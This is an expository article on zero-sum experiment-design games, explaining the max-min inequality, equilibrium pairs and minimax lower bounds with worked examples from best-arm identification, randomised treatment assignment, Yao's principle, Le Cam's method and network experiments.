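# The max-min inequality and minimax theorems in experiment-design games with randomised adversaries

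## What is an experiment-design game?

An experiment-design game is a two-player game that statisticians use to plan an experiment when they do not know the true state of the world. The experimenter chooses how to allocate her measurements, or which people get a treatment. The adversary chooses the state of the world to make her experiment perform as badly as possible. The game is zero-sum, so whatever she gains, he loses. The adversary is an imaginary opponent, used to find out how an experiment performs in the worst case. Papers often call him the skeptic, or Nature.

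Two such games are common. In one, the experimenter wants to answer a question, such as which of several drugs works best, and the adversary proposes rival hypotheses that she must rule out. In the other, she divides people into treated and untreated groups and compares them, while the adversary decides how each person would have fared without treatment.

### Players and strategies

Suppose the experimenter can choose between two experiments, A and B, and wants to rule out two false models of the world. The table gives the average evidence against each model from one run of each experiment.

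| | Rival model 1 | Rival model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 3 | 0 |
| Experiment B | 1 | 2 |

Experiment A gives strong evidence against model 1 but none against model 2. The zero means that A's results have the same distribution whether model 2 or the truth generates them, so repeating A won't help. She can get some evidence against both models from experiment B.

The experimenter picks a row p, the adversary picks a column q, and neither sees the other's choice. The entry where the row and column meet, f(p, q), is the experimenter's payoff. This is the standard layout for a finite zero-sum game, and Karlin and Peres (2015) use it throughout their textbook draft, *Game Theory, Alive*.

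A pure strategy is a single choice, here one experiment or one model. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such choices. If the experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, her expected payoff is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 against model 1 and ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 against model 2. A randomised adversary also uses a mixed strategy. If he plays model 1 with probability ⅓ and model 2 with probability ⅔ against her coin toss, the expected payoff is ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 1 = 4/3.

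A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. The adversary's best response to experiment A is model 2, which gives the experimenter a payoff of zero. The experimenter's best response to model 1 is experiment A. In a finite game, a player can find a best response by checking only pure strategies, because a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies and cannot be better than the best of them.

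### Measuring evidence

The entries in the table are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. Each is the average evidence, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, that one observation gives for the true distribution over a rival one.

An instrument gives readings that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 1. The true mean is 1, and a rival hypothesis puts it at 0. For a reading y, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, truth over rival, is y − ½. Readings average 1, so this log-ratio averages ½, which is the KL divergence per reading. Over ten readings the log-ratios add up to 5 on average. Since e⁵ is about 148, the ten readings will typically be roughly 150 times as likely under the truth as under the rival.

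For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the formula is (difference in means)² / (2σ²). When the means are two standard deviations apart, this gives 2, the entry for experiment B against model 2.

Chernoff (1973) explained in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* that this number measures how fast the probability assigned to a false hypothesis falls towards zero as data arrive from the true one. The order of the two distributions matters. The Gaussian example is symmetric, but in general the evidence for P against Q when P is true differs from the evidence for Q against P when Q is true. Chernoff pointed out that one experiment can therefore be the better choice if the first hypothesis holds and the worse choice if the second does.

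### Ruling out alternatives

Liu, Qin and You (2025), in *Pure Exploration via Frank-Wolfe Self-Play*, give a compact statement of the first main game. There are K things the experimenter can measure, which the literature calls arms, after the levers of slot machines. The true state is θ, and θᵢ describes arm i. The experimenter chooses an allocation p = (p₁, …, p_K), the share of measurements that goes to each arm. The adversary chooses an alternative ϑ, a state in which the correct answer to her question differs from the true one. The payoff is

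f(p, ϑ) = Σᵢ pᵢ KL(θᵢ, ϑᵢ),

the evidence that an average measurement gives against ϑ. The experimenter wants it large. The adversary wants it small, so he looks for a state that flips the answer while staying as close to the truth as he can, above all on the arms she measures most.

Suppose two arms have true means 1 and 0, and each reading has standard deviation 1. The experimenter wants to know which arm has the higher mean, and she splits her measurements evenly. The adversary proposes means of 0.4 and 0.6, which would give the second arm the higher mean. Each arm then contributes ½ × 0.6²/2 = 0.09, so the payoff is 0.18.

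In this game, the experimenter knows the true θ. Daniel Russo's *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) explicitly sets it up this way. A real experimenter runs the experiment because she does not know θ. The game describes the best she could do if she knew θ and only had to gather evidence that would convince a doubter.

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved that any procedure that keeps its chance of a wrong answer below a small δ, whatever the true state, needs on average at least about ln(1/δ) / v measurements, where v is the most evidence per measurement that the experimenter can guarantee in the game. When measurements differ in cost, Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, divide the payoff by the average cost of a measurement to get evidence per unit of cost. They call their version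 the Skeptic's Standoff.

In an allocation, pᵢ can be the probability that the experimenter picks arm i when drawing an arm at random before each run. Chernoff used this reading, choosing among what he called randomised experiments. Alternatively, pᵢ can be the fraction of a long series of measurements that goes to arm i, in any order, which is how Garivier and Kaufmann use it.

The mathematics is the same for both readings, because the expected evidence from one random draw and the average evidence per run in a long series are the same weighted sum. The readings differ only when there are few runs. For example, one third of ten measurements is not a whole number, and the split from ten random draws may differ noticeably from the intended one.

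### Supremum and infimum

In the two-arm example the adversary can push the payoff below 0.18. Means of 0.49 and 0.51 bring it down to about 0.1300, and means of 0.499 and 0.501 to about 0.1255. As the means get closer to 0.5, the payoff falls towards 0.125, but it reaches 0.125 only when both means equal 0.5. The second arm is then no longer better than the first, so this tie does not count as a state with a different answer.

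The adversary therefore has no smallest payoff to pick. The infimum of the payoffs he can produce, written inf, is the largest number that is less than or equal to all of them, which here is 0.125. The supremum of a set, written sup, is the smallest number that is greater than or equal to every value in the set. An infimum that some strategy reaches is a minimum, and a supremum that some strategy reaches is a maximum.

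An adversary who cannot attain his infimum has no best response, only strategies whose payoffs come arbitrarily close to the infimum. Garivier and Kaufmann exclude ties from the set of alternatives and work with the infimum. Qin and Russo include ties, which lets the adversary attain the infimum without changing its value.

### Two orders of moving

Suppose the experimenter has to announce her strategy first, and the adversary replies knowing it. If the strategy is mixed, she announces the probabilities and not the result of the draw. For each p she might announce, the worst she can expect is the infimum of f(p, q) over q. If she announces experiment A in the small table, for instance, the adversary answers with model 2 and she gets 0. She then looks for the announcement with the best worst case. The result is the maximin value,

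sup over p of inf over q of f(p, q),

the most she can guarantee when she moves first.

Now let the adversary announce first. If he commits to model 1, she replies with experiment A and collects 3, so he has reason to look for something less generous. The least he can hold her to is the minimax value,

inf over q of sup over p of f(p, q).

The minimax value is never smaller than the maximin value, and the difference between them is called the gap. Both values depend on what the players are allowed to announce, so they can change if either player may use mixed strategies as well as pure ones.

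### Assigning treatments

In the second main game, the experimenter gives the treatment to half of n people, where n is even. The variable Wᵢ is 1 if person i gets the treatment and −1 if not. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the experimenter sees only one of them. She estimates the average effect by subtracting the mean outcome of the untreated from the mean outcome of the treated.

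Suppose an experimenter gives two of four patients a treatment that does nothing. Patients 1 and 2 would score 2 on a health scale with or without it, and patients 3 and 4 would score 0. If she treats patients 1 and 2, she sees a difference of 2 between the group averages where the true effect is 0, so her squared error is 4. If she treats patients 1 and 3, the group averages are equal and her error is 0. But an adversary who sets the scores and knows she will treat patients 1 and 3 can give those two the scores of 2, which makes her squared error 4 again.

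Kallus (2013), in *Optimal a priori balance in the design of controlled experiments*, keeps two words apart that everyday speech runs together. An assignment is one particular split of the people, and a design is the probability distribution from which the experimenter draws the split. In game terms, assignments are pure strategies and designs are mixed ones. Kallus (2020), in *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design*, presents the choice of design as a zero-sum game against Nature and derives the part of the expected squared error that the design can influence:

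(1/n²) × Σ over W of p(W) × (Σᵢ Wᵢ μᵢ)².

Here p(W) is the probability of assignment W, and μᵢ is the expected sum of person i's two potential outcomes, given what the experimenter knows about that person beforehand. Nature chooses the μᵢ. For the four patients they are 4, 4, 0 and 0, and treating the first two gives 8²/16 = 4, as before. The 2020 paper allows only designs in which each assignment is as likely as its mirror image, with treated and untreated swapped. This restriction makes the estimate correct on average. It does not change the calculation, because an assignment and its mirror image have the same squared error.

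The game must limit the size of the μᵢ that Nature can choose. Multiplying them all by ten increases the squared error a hundredfold, so without a limit Nature could make the error of every design arbitrarily large, and the game would give no basis for preferring one design to another. The experimenter splits her group only once, so p(W) is the probability of W in an actual random draw, not a long-run frequency over repeated plays.

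### The sign convention

The experimenter wants to maximise evidence but minimise squared error. To cover both with one theory, we treat a loss L as the payoff f = −L, so the experimenter always maximises. This change of sign turns every supremum into an infimum and vice versa.

| Who commits first | In terms of the payoff f | In terms of the loss L = −f |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | sup over p of inf over q of f | inf over p of sup over q of L |
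| Adversary | inf over q of sup over p of f | sup over q of inf over p of L |

If the experimenter can keep her loss to at most 4 whatever the adversary does, she can guarantee a payoff of at least −4. The gap is the same size in both columns. Only the vocabulary is confusing, because statisticians who work with losses call the design with the smallest worst-case loss a "minimax design", but in terms of payoffs it is the experimenter's maximin strategy.

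### Where the idea came from

Abraham Wald introduced the idea of a statistician playing against Nature, drawing on John von Neumann's theory of zero-sum games. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Nature chooses the true probability distribution, and the experimenter chooses a rule for gathering data and acting on them. Nature's payoff is the experimenter's risk, which is the expected loss including the cost of the observations. A mixed strategy for Nature is a prior distribution over the possible true distributions.

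Wald conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to fail, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for the experimenter to behave as if Nature did, since she does not know Nature's choice. Von Neumann's theory covered players with finitely many pure strategies. Wald extended it to problems with infinitely many, as statistical problems usually have.

Wald counted the inclusion of experimental design in the decision problem among the main advances of his book. One of his examples is already an allocation problem, in which an experimenter wants to know which of two means is larger and must decide how many readings to take of each. Readings of the second have three times the standard deviation of readings of the first.

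Chernoff made the choice of experiment central to the theory in 1959. His *Sequential Design of Experiments* (reprinted in 1992) begins with a scientist whose first experiments are tentative and who forms a more definite view of the underlying theory as data come in. Chernoff's procedure likewise adapts to the data. At each step, the experimenter treats her current best estimate of the state as true and picks the randomised experiment that maximises the smallest KL divergence between that state and any alternative.

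Chernoff proved that, when there are finitely many possible states, the procedure is asymptotically optimal as the cost per observation approaches zero. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended the result to infinitely many states. In Chernoff's formula, the experimenter randomises and the adversary responds with a single alternative. Qin and Russo allow the adversary to randomise as well.

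## Why can moving first never be an advantage?

Suppose both players use only pure strategies in the game with experiments A and B and two rival models. If the experimenter moves first, A guarantees her 0 and B guarantees her 1, so she picks B and the maximin value is 1. If the adversary moves first, the experimenter can get 3 against model 1 and 2 against model 2, so the adversary picks model 2 and the minimax value is 2. Each player therefore does better by 1 when moving second.

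Some games have no gap, but no game has a negative one. For any payoff f,

sup over p of inf over q of f(p, q) ≤ inf over q of sup over p of f(p, q).

Mathematicians call this the max-min inequality.

### The proof

Let g(p) be the infimum of f(p, q) over q, which is the payoff the experimenter is guaranteed when she plays p. Let h(q) be the supremum of f(p, q) over p, which is the upper limit on her payoff when the adversary plays q.

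1. Take any p and any q. The payoff f(p, q) is one of the numbers whose infimum is g(p), so g(p) ≤ f(p, q).
2. It is also one of the numbers whose supremum is h(q), so f(p, q) ≤ h(q).
3. Together these give g(p) ≤ h(q), for every p and every q.
4. Keep q fixed and let p vary. No guarantee g(p) exceeds h(q), so the supremum of the guarantees does not exceed it either.
5. Now let q vary. The supremum of the guarantees is no greater than any ceiling h(q), so it is no greater than the infimum of the ceilings. That is the inequality.

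In the small table the guarantees are 0 and 1, the ceilings are 3 and 2, and neither guarantee exceeds either ceiling.

The proof works for any two non-empty sets of strategies and any function f. The sets can be infinite, f can be discontinuous, and neither player needs to have a best response. Conditions such as convexity and continuity matter only for showing that the two sides are equal.

Moving first can never be an advantage because an experimenter who moves second keeps every option she would have had moving first and gains new ones. She can choose a rule for replying to whatever the adversary announces, including a rule that ignores the announcement. In the pure-strategy game she has four such rules. "Always B" guarantees her 1, which is what she gets by moving first, and "A against model 1, B against model 2" guarantees her 2. The order of moves here depends on who knows whose choice,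 so an experimenter who fixes her plan a week early but keeps it secret has not moved first.

The University of Michigan's 2025 lecture notes *Minimax theorems* describe going second as advantageous for both players. It is more exact to say that going second is never a disadvantage, since in many games the order makes no difference. The result also depends on the game being zero-sum. For example, if two friends want to meet but prefer different cafés, the one who first announces where she is going gets her way.

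### Bounds from one strategy on each side

Step 3 of the proof is often more useful than the conclusion, because it lets us bound both values of the game without solving it. Any guarantee g(p) is a lower bound on both values, and any ceiling h(q) is an upper bound on both.

If both players can use mixed strategies, the experimenter can toss a fair coin between A and B. This guarantees her an expected payoff of at least 1, which is what she gets against model 2. If the adversary plays model 1 with probability ⅓ and model 2 with probability ⅔, her expected payoff is 1 from A and 5/3 from B, so no strategy can give her more than 5/3 against this mixture. Both values of the mixed game therefore lie between 1 and 5/3.

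Better strategies narrow the range. If she plays A with probability 0.3, she expects 1.6 against model 1 and 1.4 against model 2, which guarantees 1.4. If he plays model 1 with probability 0.4, A earns 1.2 and B earns 1.6, so she can expect at most 1.6. The range is now 1.4 to 1.6, so she knows that her strategy is within 0.2 of the best possible without knowing what the best is. If the two bounds are equal, the strategies form an equilibrium pair.

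Statisticians mostly use the adversary's side of this. They can show that an experiment is good by analysing it alone, but showing that no experiment could do much better requires a bound on every possible experiment. A single mixed strategy for the adversary provides one, because the ceiling it sets applies to all experiments. In the game of ruling out rival hypotheses, a ceiling on the evidence per measurement implies a minimum number of measurements.

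### Yao's principle

Computer scientists know the same argument as Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1977. A randomised algorithm is a mixed strategy over deterministic algorithms, and the adversary chooses the input. *Yao's Minimax Lemma* (Singla, 2022) proves the half used for lower bounds. The expected cost of a randomised algorithm on its worst input is at least its average cost over any distribution of inputs. That average is a weighted average of the costs of deterministic algorithms on the same distribution, so it is at least the lowest of those costs. To show that every randomised algorithm has an expected cost of at least c on some input, it is therefore enough to find one distribution of inputs on which every deterministic algorithm has an average cost of at least c.

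In one of Singla's examples, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for B, without knowing how long the season will last. Suppose the adversary ends the season after each day with probability 1/B. On any morning, buying costs B. Renting for one more day and buying tomorrow if the season continues costs an average of 1 + (1 − 1/B) × B = B. Every rule for when to buy therefore has an expected cost of B.

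With B = 10, a skier who knew the length of the season in advance would pay about 6.5 on average. So no rule, randomised or not, can guarantee a cost below about 1.5 times what she would pay with that knowledge. As B grows, the ratio approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Singla had earlier derived a randomised rule that achieves the same ratio, so the upper and lower bounds match.

*Minimax Principle*, a page of University of Waterloo course notes, calls this argument only the "easy" direction of Yao's principle. The full principle adds that some distribution of inputs is always hard enough to make the bound exact. The easy direction does not depend on this minimax theorem, which fails in some models of randomised computation.

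One example from the same notes resembles an experiment. Suppose an experimenter checks pairs of points in a 100-point network for links, to find out whether the points split into two groups with no links inside either group. The adversary divides the points into two halves, links every point in one half to every point in the other, and tosses a coin. On tails he adds one more link at random inside one of the halves, where there are 2,450 possible pairs. If she checks 245 pairs, she finds the extra link at most one time in ten. Otherwise she sees the same thing on heads and tails and gives the same answer, so she is wrong at least 45 per cent of the time. By Yao's principle, any randomised way of checking 245 pairs is wrong at least 45 per cent of the time on some network.

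### Le Cam's method

Le Cam's method uses the same trick for estimation. The adversary picks two states that differ in the quantity the experimenter wants to estimate but produce nearly the same data, then chooses between them with a fair coin. An estimator that came close to the truth in both states could be used to tell them apart reliably, which is impossible if the data are similar enough. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) contains a compact version of this argument.

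Suppose the two true values are a distance δ apart. Whatever single number she reports, the squared errors under the two values add up to at least δ²/2, which happens when she reports the midpoint. She can avoid this loss only when the data distinguish the states. Total variation distance, written TV, measures how well they do so: it is 0 when the two data distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Her average squared error is therefore at least

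(δ²/4) × (1 − TV).

*Statistical decision theory in thermodynamics* (2026) applies this to the mean of a Gaussian distribution with known standard deviation σ, using n readings. The KL divergence between the two data distributions is nδ²/(2σ²), which limits TV to at most δ√n/(2σ). For any estimator, some value of the mean then gives an expected squared error of at least

(δ²/4) × (1 − δ√n/(2σ)).

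If δ is tiny, the adversary can cause little error, and if δ is large, the experimenter can infer his choice from the data. The bound is largest at δ = 4σ/(3√n), where it is about 0.15 σ²/n. The plain average of the readings has an expected squared error of σ²/n whatever the mean is. The smallest achievable worst-case error is therefore between about 0.15 σ²/n and σ²/n.

The true value is the upper end, σ²/n. If the adversary draws the mean from a Gaussian distribution instead of choosing between two points, the bound rises towards σ²/n as the distribution widens. With σ = 1, 100 readings and a Gaussian of standard deviation 1, the bound is 99 per cent of σ²/n. The two-point bound was loose because it limited the adversary to two means.

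Mixing over many states can also change how a bound grows with the size of the problem. Suppose the experimenter measures d unknown means once each, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and wants to know whether they are all zero. If she knows the single alternative in advance, she can succeed once the absolute values of the means add up to a few times σ√d. An adversary who makes all the means equally small and picks their signs at random can hide a total of around σd^(3/4), which is ten times σ√d when d = 10,000. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) contains a lower bound of this size for a more general problem, in which the means need only be close to zero under the null hypothesis. The proof compares two mixtures, one for each hypothesis, and shows that the data they produce are hard to tell apart.

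### Experiments on networks

In these Gaussian examples, the experimenter's measurements are fixed, and she chooses only how to analyse them. *A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments* (Kandiros, Harshaw and Sävje, 2026) lets her choose the design as well. It covers experiments in which one person's treatment can affect another, as when vaccinating someone protects their friends. The experimenter knows the network of n people, and each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment and their neighbours'. The adversary chooses the potential outcomes, with a limit on their average square, and the loss is the expected squared error.

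The experimenter may want to estimate the direct effect (treating one person while her neighbours go untreated) or the global effect (treating everybody instead of nobody). Either way, two potential outcomes matter for each of the n people, 2n in all. Kandiros and his co-authors put these outcomes in a conflict graph and join two of them with an edge if no assignment could reveal both.

Suppose we want to estimate the direct effect of a treatment on two friends. Treating neither reveals both untreated outcomes. Treating only one reveals her treated outcome but nothing useful about the other friend, who now has a treated neighbour. Treating both reveals nothing useful. Each friend has a treated and an untreated outcome, which makes six pairs of outcomes, and five of these pairs are in conflict because no single assignment reveals both outcomes in the pair.

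Any assignment reveals an independent set of outcomes, meaning that no two of them conflict. Let I be the size of the largest such set. Kandiros and colleagues give the adversary two mixtures. In the first, he sets a random half of the 2n outcomes to 1 and the rest to 0. In the second, he sets slightly more than half to 1. The experimenter sees at most I outcomes, so she can't detect a difference in the share of 1s much smaller than 1/√I, and her squared error is at least a constant times 1/I. The same pair of mixtures gives this bound for every design.

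Their other lower bound uses mixtures that depend on the design. Suppose every outcome conflicts with at least d others, and let t be a threshold probability.

- If the design reveals some outcome with probability t or more, the adversary hides an effect among the outcomes that conflict with it. Whenever she sees that outcome, she sees none of the others. Her squared error is then at least of order td/n.
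- If the design reveals every outcome with probability below t, she usually sees at most about 4tn of them, and the polling argument gives an error of order 1/(tn).

Setting t = 1/√d makes the two equal, so the error is at least of order √d/n for any design. In this argument the adversary moves after the experimenter chooses her design but before she chooses her estimator. By the max-min inequality, he does at least as well this way as he would by moving before both choices, and at most as well as he would by moving after both. The bound therefore also holds for the worst-case error, where he moves last.

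An upper bound comes from a design that randomly draws the outcomes the experimenter would like to see, then settles conflicts in order of importance. Its worst-case error is at most 8.92 λ/n, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the conflict graph's adjacency matrix and lies between the average and the maximum number of conflicts per outcome. If a few outcomes conflict with almost all the others, the experimenter can do better by ignoring them and accepting a small bias. When one outcome conflicts with all the others and there are no other conflicts, this lowers the error from order 1/√n to order 1/n, which matches the lower bound.

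The table shows, up to constant factors, how the bounds grow when everyone has d neighbours. The last two rows hold for nearly all such networks if d is small compared with n for the direct effect, and small compared with √n for the global effect.

| Network and effect | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No influence between people, average effect | 1/n | 1/n |
| Any network, direct effect | √d/n | d/n |
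| Random network, direct effect | d/(n log d) | d/n |
| Random network, global effect | d/n | d²/n |

The bounds in the second row differ by a factor of √d, and neither can be tightened without more information about the network. The best achievable error is of order d/n in some ring-shaped networks, but only of order √d/n in some networks from finite geometry, where d is around n^(2/3). With a million people and d = 10,000, the first rate is 100 times the second. For the global effect on random networks, the factor of d is still unexplained.

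The constants in the lower bounds are tiny, 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ in one theorem and 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ in the other, so the bounds are much more useful for understanding how the error grows with n and d than for predicting the error of a particular experiment.

The lower and upper bounds both apply to the best worst-case error when the experimenter commits first, so the distance between them is not the gap of the game. They differ because nobody has found a better adversary or design, and Kandiros and colleagues suspect that there may be no easy way to find one. They conjecture that even approximating the best achievable error is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists do not expect any fast algorithm to do it for all graphs. The error depends on the independent sets of the conflict graph, and approximating the size of a graph's largest independent set is already NP-hard. For the direct effect, the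 conjecture would mean that no fast algorithm could determine, for every network in which each person has d neighbours, whether the best error is close to √d/n or to d/n.

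## How does an equilibrium pair prove that the two values are equal?

In the game with experiments A and B, one mixed strategy for each player placed both values between 1.4 and 1.6. Better strategies shrink this range to a single number. Suppose the experimenter plays A with probability ¼ and B with probability ¾, and the adversary gives each rival model probability ½.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Even mix of models |
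|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Experiment B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| ¼ A and ¾ B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The bottom row shows that her strategy guarantees her 1.5 against either model, and so against any mixture of them. The last column shows that his strategy limits her to 1.5 whichever experiment she runs. Both values of the mixed game are therefore 1.5.

These two strategies form an equilibrium pair, also called a saddle point. In general, (p*, q*) is an equilibrium pair if

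f(p, q*) ≤ f(p*, q*) ≤ f(p*, q) for every p and every q.

The left inequality means that p* is a best response to q*, and the right inequality means that q* is a best response to p*, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

### From a pair to equal values

Any equilibrium pair gives the chain

sup over p of inf over q of f(p, q) ≥ inf over q of f(p*, q) = f(p*, q*) = sup over p of f(p, q*) ≥ inf over q of sup over p of f(p, q).

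1. The experimenter could announce p*, so the maximin value is at least what p* guarantees.
2. No q brings the payoff against p* below f(p*, q*), and q* brings it exactly there. The guarantee of p* is therefore f(p*, q*).
3. No p raises the payoff against q* above f(p*, q*), and p* reaches it. The ceiling set by q* is therefore f(p*, q*) too.
4. The adversary could announce q*, so the minimax value is at most that ceiling.

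The maximin value is therefore at least as large as the minimax value. By the max-min inequality, it is also at most the minimax value, so both equal f(p*, q*).

So p* attains the supremum in the maximin value and q* attains the infimum in the minimax value. An experimenter can publish an equilibrium strategy in advance without losing anything. Karlin and Peres describe the value of a game as an amount each player can secure even when the opponent knows their strategy.

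The argument does not use convexity, compactness or continuity. Harrow, Lowe and Witteveen (2026), in *Randomized truncation of quantum states*, state it for arbitrary sets of strategies, right after a minimax theorem that needs compact convex sets and a continuous payoff. Conditions like these help to prove that an equilibrium exists, but once one has been found, the two inequalities are enough to prove that the values are equal.

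### From equal values to a pair

The converse needs an extra condition. Suppose both values equal v, some p* attains the supremum in the maximin value, and some q* attains the infimum in the minimax value. Then

v = inf over q of f(p*, q) ≤ f(p*, q*) ≤ sup over p of f(p, q*) = v.

All the middle terms must equal v, so f(p*, q*) is both the lowest payoff possible against p* and the highest possible against q*, as the definition of an equilibrium pair requires. *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) proves both directions of the equivalence for strategies that are points in finite-dimensional space. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý et al., 2025) states it for any payoff function on any two sets.

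Equal values and attained optima are both needed for an equilibrium, and neither is enough alone. In the table without randomisation, both players attain their optimum, she with B and he with model 2, but the values differ. B with model 2 is not an equilibrium, because he would switch to model 1 and cut her payoff from 2 to 1. Afiouni and colleagues found another case in a game where two players divide soldiers among battlefields and then fight on each. If the payoff is the expected result on the worst battlefield, there may be no equilibrium even though both players can randomise and both attain their optimum. When there is none, the two values must differ.

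The values can also be equal when a player has no optimal strategy. *Saddle points in completely regular topological spaces* (Kamburova, Marinov and Zlateva, 2023) gives a small example. The experimenter picks a number x strictly between 0 and 1, the adversary picks a number y greater than 0 and at most 1, and the experimenter's payoff is x − y. If she moves first, he plays 1 whatever x is, which leaves her with x − 1. She can get this as close to 0 as she likes but never to 0. If he moves first, his best choice is again 1, and her payoff can again approach 0 but not reach it. Both values are 0, but there is no equilibrium, because for every x a larger one would give her a higher payoff.

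The two values are also equal without an equilibrium in the two-arm example, with true means 1 and 0, when ties do not count. An even split of measurements guarantees 0.125, but the adversary has no best response to it. If he proposes means of 0.5 − t and 0.5 + t, each arm's proposed mean is 0.5 + t away from its true mean, so every allocation earns (0.5 + t)²/2. As t shrinks, this upper bound falls towards 0.125, so both values are 0.125. If ties do count, the even split and proposed means of 0.5 for both arms form an equilibrium pair.

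### Approximate equilibria

Strategies that nearly form an equilibrium are enough to prove equality. Call (p′, q′) an ε-equilibrium if the ceiling set by q′ exceeds the guarantee of p′ by at most ε:

sup over p of f(p, q′) − inf over q of f(p′, q) ≤ ε.

*Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020) calls this difference the Nash gap and uses it to define approximate equilibria. In an ε-equilibrium, the Nash gap is at most ε. Both values of the game lie between the guarantee and the ceiling, so they also differ by at most ε. If there is an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε, the values differ by less than any positive number, so they are equal.

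The converse also holds, even if neither player has an optimal strategy. If both values equal a finite number v, then for every ε > 0 the experimenter has a strategy that guarantees more than v − ε/2, and the adversary has one that holds her below v + ε/2. Together these strategies form an ε-equilibrium. So when the two values are finite, they are equal exactly when an ε-equilibrium exists for every ε > 0.

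In the game with payoff x − y, the choices x = 0.99 and y = 1 form a 0.01-equilibrium. In the two-arm game without ties, an even split guarantees a payoff of 0.125, and proposed means of 0.49 and 0.51 cap the payoff at about 0.130.

Many authors define an ε-equilibrium differently, as a pair from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching. In the previous section, she played A with probability 0.3 and he played model 1 with probability 0.4, which gave her an expected payoff of 1.48. She could gain 0.12 by switching and he could gain 0.08. These gains add up to 0.2, the gap between the guarantee of 1.4 and the ceiling of 1.6. Under this definition the gap can be as large as 2ε, but the two values are still equal when ε can be as small as we like.

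Kamburova and colleagues use a third definition, in which each player's strategy is within ε/3 of the best that player can do. They apply it only to games whose gap is already known to be zero, so it cannot be used to prove equality. With it they show, for a wide class of games, that an ε-equilibrium is an exact equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which each player incurs a penalty of less than ε that depends on their own choice. For example, if the experimenter in the x − y game is penalised by the amount that x exceeds 0.99, she no longer has a reason to go higher, and x = 0.99 with y = 1 becomes an exact equilibrium.

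### Games with several equilibria

Two friends who prefer different cafés can settle on either one, and each arrangement is an equilibrium. But if each of them follows a different arrangement, they miss each other. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game. Suppose (p₁, q₁) and (p₂, q₂) are both equilibrium pairs. Then

f(p₁, q₁) ≤ f(p₁, q₂) ≤ f(p₂, q₂) ≤ f(p₂, q₁) ≤ f(p₁, q₁).

The two outer inequalities hold because (p₁, q₁) is an equilibrium, and the two inner ones hold because (p₂, q₂) is also an equilibrium. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. All equilibria of the game therefore have the same value.

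The players can also swap strategies between pairs. For any p and q,

f(p, q₂) ≤ f(p₂, q₂) = f(p₁, q₂) = f(p₁, q₁) ≤ f(p₁, q),

which makes (p₁, q₂) an equilibrium pair. The same argument works for (p₂, q₁). The experimenter can therefore pick any of her equilibrium strategies without wondering which one the adversary expects.

She might care which equilibrium strategy she picks. Suppose we add an experiment C that gives evidence of 1.5 against each rival model. C alone guarantees 1.5, and the adversary's even mix still limits every experiment to 1.5, so C is an equilibrium strategy. The old mixture of A and B is also one, as is any mixture of it with C. She can choose among them on other grounds, such as cost or the convenience of running the same experiment every time.

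We could have seen a sign of this in the old equilibrium, where C does as well as A and B against the adversary's even mix even though her strategy never uses it. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) proves that in any finite zero-sum game, if an unused pure strategy does as well as the ones a player uses, the equilibrium is not the only one.

### Guessing and verifying

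The probabilities ¼ and ½ come from choosing each player's strategy to leave the opponent indifferent. Let p be the probability that the experimenter plays A. Her expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p against model 1 and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against model 2. These are equal when p = ¼, and both are then 1.5. Let q be the probability that the adversary plays model 1. The experimenter's expected payoff is 3q from A and q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q from B. These are equal when q = ½, and both are again 1.5.

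An equalising strategy is one that gives the same payoff whatever the opponent does. If each player has one, the two together are an equilibrium pair, because neither player can change the payoff by switching.

*A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) includes a formula for finite tables that we can use to check the value. Every table contains a square block of rows and columns whose determinant, divided by the sum of its cofactors, equals the value of the game. Here the block is the whole table. Its determinant is 3 × 2 − 0 × 1 = 6 and its cofactors 2, −1, 0 and 3 add up to 4, so the value is 6/4 = 1.5.

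The experimenter's probabilities depend on the adversary's options, so stronger evidence from an experiment can, surprisingly, lead her to run it less often. If A gave evidence of 5 against model 1 instead of 3, by the same calculation she would run A with probability 1/6 instead of 1/4. She would need fewer runs of A to get enough evidence against model 1, and only B gives any evidence against model 2. The value would rise to 5/3.

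An equalising strategy for one player does not by itself prove that the two values are equal. Suppose A gives evidence of 3 against model 1 and 2 against model 2, while B gives 0 and 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average of 1.5 against either model, but A alone guarantees 2. The adversary has no equalising strategy, because A gives more evidence than B against both models. The equilibrium is A with model 2, and the value is 2. Neither player randomises, so this pair proves equality even when only pure strategies are allowed.

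In larger games, the experimenter guesses a strategy for each side and then checks two things:

- Against q*, no pure strategy of the experimenter earns more than f(p*, q*).
- Against p*, no pure strategy of the adversary leaves her with less than f(p*, q*).

Mixed strategies need no separate check. Qin and Russo verify the equilibrium of their Skeptic's Standoff in this way.

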